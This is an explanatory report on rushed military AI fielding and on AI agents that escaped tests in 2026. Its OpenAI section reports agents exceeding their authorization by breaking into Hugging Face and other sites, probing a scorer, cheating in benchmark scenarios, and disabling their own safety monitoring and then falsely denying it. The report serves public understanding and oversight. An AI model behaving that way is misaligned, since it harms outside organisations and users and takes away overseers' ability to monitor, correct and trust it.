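| Barrier Removal Board | A monthly board can waive requirements that are not in a statute and refer other obstacles to senior officials |
| "Blockers" | Officials must remove obstacles to fast fielding, in a list that includes security approval, test and evaluation, and certification |
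| "Any lawful use" | New contracts for AI services must let the military use them for any lawful purpose |
| Speed measures | Officials report monthly on how fast seven flagship projects deploy AI; future funding depends mainly on usage and effect on missions |

Hegseth ordered officials to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes test and evaluation. He probably meant that testing itself gets in the way, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but the wording could also mean removing whatever holds up testing. In a speech that month, he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

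Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The memorandum contains no estimate of either risk and no exception for uses where an error could kill someone, though one of its flagship projects covers AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

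The board cannot waive laws, so the law still requires operational tests of major weapon programs, but a subscription to a commercial chatbot is unlikely to count as such a program. According to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the defence act of December 2025 added requirements for a policy on AI security and governance within 180 days and a team to assess AI models by June 2026. That team has until June 2027 to produce standards for performance and testing. Congress also ordered protected environments for experiments with AI. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not set up the environments, the team or a new committee on AI governance, according to Kane and Chaudhry, although all three deadlines had passed.

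The safeguards in the Pentagon's manual for testing AI are weaker because the manual is department policy rather than statute, so the board can probably waive it. The manual requires evaluators to use data independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model can't score well by having seen the answers. It also requires programs to watch for changes in performance after fielding.

In June President Trump signed a memorandum that repeated the one-month deadline. It lists reliability and control of AI among its goals, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it gives no office the responsibility or money to ensure them. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how the military uses their technology.

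### GenAI.mil

The memorandum's most visible project, GenAI.mil, was already running. This website, which gives military staff access to commercial chatbots, opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) cites reporting that the rollout was hasty and that some staff learned of it only when a pop-up appeared on their screens.

GenAI.mil passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and had 1.7 million by the end of August, out of about three million people with access. In September, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported a further jump. These figures show that people want the tools, or at least try them, but not how often the answers are wrong or whether anyone notices. Early users praised the platform for writing memos and making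 slides, while some officials worried about invented answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal and cleared both for sensitive but unclassified information. Grok's public version had praised Hitler a year earlier. Hegseth had promised Grok for January, and the Pentagon had announced its agreement with OpenAI on 9 February, though an official quoted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) said the department was moving at "wartime speed". *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT arrived after months of security testing.

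Before software may run on a military network, officials must authorise it. They mainly check whether it would make the network less secure, and do little to check whether its answers are correct. Courtney found that authorisation routinely takes the services three to six months or longer, so existing procedures can't meet a 30-day deadline. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no Pentagon decision-maker reported getting approval in under six months. They favour faster security approval with continuous monitoring, but want a separate test of whether a model does what its vendor claims.

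Claude is missing from the platform because Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to stop using its products. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal and baseless. There is a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide what the military may do with a lawful product, but it would be stronger if the Pentagon could test the products well enough to set its own sensible limits.

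A chatbot error nearly led to a confrontation with China during the Iran war. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to Ynet's summary of that article, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the cargo, and the chatbot misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report.

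Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, so GenAI.mil may not have been involved. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because the format gave readers a reason to trust an unchecked claim.

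### Why the Pentagon is in a hurry

The memorandum's slogans understate the case for fielding models quickly. A general-purpose model can fall well behind the best available within months. If approval takes a year, soldiers get a model that makes mistakes newer models avoid, and an enemy with a newer model may plan faster or find more weaknesses in the soldiers' software. Kane and Chaudhry criticize the policy but think that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago.

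Soldiers may also find their own tools if the armed forces don't supply any. Kreps writes that troops in Ukraine coordinated through WhatsApp and Telegram, which were convenient but exposed information about who was talking to whom. The Ukrainian government banned Telegram on official devices in September 2024. An approved chatbot with known faults could be safer than thousands of soldiers pasting documents into a public one.

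Jack Shanahan, who led Maven before he ran the joint AI office, told an audience that military AI will become outdated if nobody updates it during a war, and that an enemy may corrupt it until it is worse than no AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He suggested training specialists to test updates within combat units, since a central laboratory would be too slow.

Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors. Kreps reports that developers have added features while units were fighting, with updates arriving in days. This is good evidence that a wartime force can change its software quickly, but weaker evidence that the changes were correct, since she gives no error rates before and after them.

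Ukrainian drone makers are also cautious about automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs one of the companies, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because most are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company the publication interviewed said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator. These firms have an interest in sounding responsible, but with an enemy at the front, they also have strong reason to automate whatever works.

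The pressure from China is harder to assess, because its armed forces disclose little about how they test or update AI. In his memorandum, Hegseth describes the United States as ahead and tells it to "build on its lead". In the race models, a large lead allows a competitor to take precautions. If officials fear that the lead is shrinking, they need to explain how quickly, and how much of it the United States would lose by testing for a few more weeks. According to Graham, the Pentagon's AI chief has answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament" is the wrong approach. Testing a model before using it to choose targets is a much smaller concession than disarmament.

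### What the testers object to

In May 2025, eight months before he listed testing among the blockers, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E) by about half, to 46 posts, and gave it seven days to comply. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025), written by the office's two previous directors, puts the loss at 80 percent of its resources. Both figures may be right, since the office also lost support contractors. The AI assurance team in the Pentagon's AI office has also shrunk.

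Schmidt and Guertin support frequent updates and want frontline units to try them, as long as the trials are controlled and reversible. They object to dismissing experienced testers before automated tools can replace them. They also think cutting tests may slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits nobody has explained. Too much trust is at least as serious a risk. At Central Command, some staff relied on a check that Maven did not provide.

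Shanahan is enthusiastic about quick updates but shares some of these worries. He said rushing systems into use for fear of losing to China would be risky, because the armed forces would then discover on the battlefield that the systems don't work as intended.

The same article describes how tests can mislead when they leave out real conditions. A program built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, beat a human pilot in simulated dogfights. When engineers put it in a real aircraft with safety pilots aboard, they kept switching it off, often because of the manoeuvres that had impressed people in the simulator. Josh Wallin, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, uses the case to argue that operators should take part in development and testing from the start.

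Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects more of the case for speed. She told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had apparently allowed before signing contracts with four AI companies in 2025. She thought commercial models would probably fall short of the standards for critical military systems, and that independent assessors should verify the companies' claims about them.

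Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this argument back to the nuclear arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed numerical limits on the danger from nuclear power. His upper bound was one death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI, and that companies use talk of a race to set lower standards for themselves.

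The history is useful because it shows that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still write down how much risk it will accept. The argument for excluding human performance as a standard is less convincing. In the 2024 figures, human analysts misidentified 16 percent of objects. If a tool misidentified 5 percent and its errors were no more harmful, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths, even if 5 percent exceeded a limit set in advance.

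### Is 30 days enough?

How many answers testers need to check depends on how rare serious errors have to be. If they check n answers and find no serious errors, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. An expert who needs ten minutes per answer and works 168 hours in a month could check about 1,000 answers, so finding no serious errors would put the rate below about 0.3 percent at that level of confidence.

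| Serious errors must be rarer than | Answers to check | Expert hours | Experts needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 30 |

Three people could therefore check a model for one moderately risky task in time. But these figures hold only if the testers find no errors, and they cover only one task and one version. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released four major versions a year, testers would have to start on a new one every 11 days. Checking a single task to the strictest standard in the table would occupy nearly two thirds of the staff that Hegseth left at DOT&E.

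Automated testing would help a great deal. Testers can keep a fixed set of questions with known answers, run each new version on it within hours and look for regressions. This works best for faults they already know about. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well on these tests even though it made the model's answers flattering.

It also takes time for people to learn which errors a model tends to make. An analyst who has found that one version misreads shipping documents may learn to check them, then receive a new version that reads them well but makes up dates. Even if the new model makes fewer errors overall, the analyst no longer knows which outputs to check. Kane and Chaudhry propose testing operators together with each model at the pace of real operations. Such a test would be hard to prepare, run and analyse in a month.

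Courtney, a Navy officer who accepts the demand for speed, suggests testing more dangerous systems more thoroughly. Chatbots for office work would go through 72 hours of automated checks. Tools for tasks such as predicting repairs would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. AI for weapons and targeting would need the full process in the testing manual, however long it took. Wallin also warns against testing a personnel system as if it were a weapon.

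Under such a scheme, most of GenAI.mil's users could have new models sooner than they do now. A targeting unit would keep the last version that had passed its tests until the next one passed too. It might then be a few months behind the public, which is a disadvantage if an enemy is using something better. But Hegseth's memorandum sets the same 30-day target for both kinds of user.

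## OpenAI's agents in 2026

In 2026, while OpenAI was training and evaluating AI agents, models that work through long tasks on a computer by themselves, some of them broke into other organisations' systems. The Pentagon's former testing chiefs wanted more tests before soldiers used a new model, but at OpenAI the tests themselves caused harm.

Months before the worst case, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models would come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees said the company added no security measures in response, according to the full article, which DT Next reprinted. They spoke anonymously, but The New York Times saw the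 messages.

### Ten weeks of warning signs

OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work alone and many to work offline. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the longer technical report published with it describe how that arrangement failed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents, which start using the same place as a message board |
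| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the board; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff shut down the affected system and cancel the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
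| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

Staff saw the problem about eight weeks before the company understood how serious it was. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or why it mattered, so they repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

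### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

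METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had produced them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and left, while others expressed similar doubts and carried on.

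According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI (2026) also found that they had used accounts on four other services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in a campaign of four and a half days, two and a half of them inside its own systems.

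Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. It made this public on 21 July.

METR's inquiry supports the figures for the scale of the attack, but it had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The investigators did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings, which is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company but may be incomplete.

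### Incidents that came out later

The public learned about Hugging Face fairly quickly, partly because the victim had already announced the attack. Other incidents took longer to emerge.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July | OpenAI disclosed its part eight days after the attack ended |
| More than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki | From mid-May | Outside researchers published the evidence in early September |
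| Breach of an Australian health data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| Unrequested actions on US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September |
| Uploads of at least 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users | Not public | OpenAI disclosed them on 25 September |

OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. It said it had kept quiet because the case resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That is a weak reason, because outsiders need to know the number of similar cases to judge how common the fault is. Reuters, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, cited four people who said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.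 Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces of the agents on at least 12 more websites.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government learned of the breach three months late, so it could not warn anyone or check its other systems in the meantime.

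The 53 images came from people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data but, as Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* points out, had not agreed to let an agent put their pictures on image-hosting sites. In the American cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission said no private information was involved, and the Education Department found no effect on its website or databases.

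By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. It also told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The two totals may count different things, and most of the 80 incidents may have harmed no one. But American law largely let OpenAI decide what to publish. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

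### When a test is a form of use

No update to ChatGPT could have prevented the break-in, because customers were not running the agents that carried it out. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the test used a version with much weaker safeguards than the one customers had. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make an agent over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

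OpenAI had a sound reason to remove safeguards for the test. If a model refuses to hack, testers learn little about how well it could hack for someone who got around the refusal. But a test without safeguards needs stronger barriers and closer monitoring than ordinary use, and OpenAI monitored it less. The company already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations.

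In most of the earlier cases, the makers should have tested for longer before release. In OpenAI's test, more time under the same conditions would have given the agents more time on the internet. The Marines killed in the V-22 trials in 2000 knew that the aircraft they were aboard was being tested, but Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to refuse. Keeping a model unreleased therefore protects outsiders only if the developer can also keep the model from reaching them.

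### Two pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI could at least withdraw the prototype completely, which would have been impossible if anyone had been able to download it. By the end of July, the company had stopped running the model and restricted access to its weights. OpenAI's other agents needed a broader correction.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company strengthened the barriers around its tests and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

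OpenAI told Fortune (2026) and other reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. It had also concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but engineers had already used what they learned from the attack to improve the monitors, so the earlier version might have done worse.

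On 3 September, eight days after publishing its report on the break-in, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that "safety has to become our top priority". The company had strengthened Astra's safeguards, but it was still reviewing what its agents had done in past runs.

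That review led OpenAI to contact dozens of organisations. The review also uncovered internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, and the latest model had broken through the new safeguards to get online. OpenAI's repairs in July and August had both failed to keep its agents offline. On 25 September it paused training again and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

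Three days later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. If a user asks an agent to tidy one folder and it also deletes files in another, it has exceeded its authorization. If it then reports only that it tidied the first folder, the user may not find the damage until they need the files.

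Jain described a trade-off in how "lazy" a model is. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is not very useful, but one that never gives up may ignore limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown the same kind of persistence on impossible tasks.

OpenAI deserves credit for accepting a delay because of a safety concern. In April 2025 it had released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily remove the cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd even to debate the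 decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after withholding its predecessor. It had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also expanded monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, because it rated the new model's risk as critical in cybersecurity and high in biology and chemistry, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a high rating for the ability to speed up AI development.

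These are mostly containment measures. Cutting off the internet during training protects other people's websites, but customers' agents often need the internet to do their work. Filters catch dangerous requests, but no one had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Only the new model's behavior can show whether OpenAI corrected the two faults that held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some outside evidence is encouraging. In December the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

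| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of all the models tested. But OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so the public cannot tell how much of the low rate comes from changes made after September. Jain also worried about agents exceeding their permissions, which they can do even when they complete a task honestly. A cheating rate of 0.8 percent would still mean 8,000 cases in a million runs if ordinary work offered as many opportunities to cheat as the test.

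A company that relies on monitoring to catch an agent's mistakes has to keep the agent from changing the monitor. In October OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents inside the company had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

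### California's lawsuit

The day before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without enough oversight. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blamed a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

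California is asking a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. It might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. Court-ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalties to a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

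OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for tracking incidents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first part of the reply is largely correct, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems. The Decoder reported soon after the break-in that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major companies.

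This defence may also help the state. The more often agents had already escaped from tests elsewhere, the harder it is for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But many companies disclosed their incidents only after July, so the court would need to establish what OpenAI knew at the time. The alerts in OpenAI's own systems are better evidence of this than incidents at rivals.

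### Competition or poor security?

The executives' reply to the two employees is the most direct evidence that haste played a part. After a specific warning about monitoring, the executives reportedly cited release dates as the reason to keep testing quickly. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security told The New York Times that OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a lab that had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard for business customers at the time.

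The link to the break-in is weaker. The executives' reported answer concerned release dates and did not mention a rival. According to OpenAI, none of the models that attacked Hugging Face was awaiting release, so no launch depended directly on finishing that evaluation. A hurried company may still neglect the systems and staff that all its tests share, but that is an inference.

There is much stronger evidence of poor security practice. One team saw forbidden internet access in May, and the people who later handled the outage did not know what it meant. On-call staff found the message board in June and let the test run. Nobody had applied the existing monitoring software to the riskiest tests. All of these failures could have happened without competitive pressure.

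Outside researchers also had trouble getting OpenAI to take ordinary security flaws seriously. When the security firm Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's chief information security officer called it "pretty sad" that the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, another group's report on a flaw that could expose private chats made no progress until one of its researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws that outsiders reported.

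Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, thinks the problem is in some sense specific to OpenAI because of its bad security and sloppy training, but that other AI companies are not much better. If so, either they all face the same pressure to hurry or nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, and a list of incidents cannot show which. Safeguards that OpenAI built during a deliberate pause also failed, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty is technical.

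Competition can encourage poor practice by making companies reluctant to divert resources to precautions. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches. With a fixed supply of computers, OpenAI would have to give up about one run in six, a significant loss for a company that fears falling behind. But in the autumn it paused training, scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and seven weeks later still released a successor that beat Anthropic's best model on a test of professional work. It could probably have paused for two weeks in the spring, when its employees first asked for better monitoring, without serious harm to its competitive position.

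## Attempts to limit early release

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to continue. A company in a hurry is more likely to respect a limit that it announced beforehand or that someone else enforces. AI companies have written such limits into their safety policies, and governments have begun to add their own.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model rated "High" could make known kinds of severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could make new kinds of harm possible, so it needs safeguards even during development.

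OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an exception for competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. The framework allows an adjustment only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

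Suppose that OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60. OpenAI could drop to 61 and still be more protective, so the condition about overall risk is the main limit on how far it can weaken its filters. Whether that condition is met is a matter of judgement. People planning an attack might use the rival's model anyway, and then weaker filters at OpenAI would add little risk. They would add much more if OpenAI's model was more capable or easier to get. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group and don't need outside approval.

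Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the objections. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the exception showed that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, called it part of an accelerating race to the bottom. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that developers were releasing models without the safety documents they had promised. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Bogen's complaint is harder to answer than the objections to what the exception might allow, because it concerns what companies had already done.

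*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's pause after the Hugging Face attack was its first over safety concerns. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI also concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and its framework had committed it to pausing at that level. The pause counts against Marcus's view that only competition governs OpenAI's decisions. But the attack had already given the company a strong reason to stop, so nobody can tell whether the commitment alone would have led to a pause. OpenAI also decided when its new safeguards were good enough to resume training, and it plans to revise the framework again.

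Anthropic changed its rules more fundamentally. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it promised to introduce a matching set of safeguards if a model reached a certain level of danger, and to stop developing and releasing such models until it had them. The version of 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

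Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post explaining the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had acted slowly. The policy's higher levels might also require security that no company could achieve alone.

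Some commitments in the new policy still depend on what competitors do. Its promises to delay cover only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at the same level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
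| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No promise to delay |

In the mathematical race models, a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and Anthropic has more or less adopted this as policy. It promises to wait when it would lose little by waiting, but makes no such promise when a careless rival is close, which is when the temptation to release early would be greatest.

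Semafor reported that an executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, who directs the evaluator METR, found the change understandable but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm limits justifies one small concession after another. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it admit this openly rather than quietly break them later.

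Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, were cautiously in favour of the change, although they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would imitate it, since 11 had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first. But the old promise was weaker than many people believed. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on risk, including the risk from some models that only its staff use.

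OpenAI's arrangement looks safer as written, because the stricter rule applies until the company publicly justifies an exception. Anthropic's stricter rule applies only when the company has good evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack. Either company can also rewrite its policy at any time, and Anthropic had published four more versions by 8 July.

### Mythos for defenders first

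Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers with the same model could have used such flaws before anyone repaired them.

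On 7 April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also committed up to $100 million in free use. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer Willison (2026) said the restriction sounded necessary.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
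| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 10 June | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard visible |
| 12 June | The US government restricts exports of both models; Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard |

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model had found.

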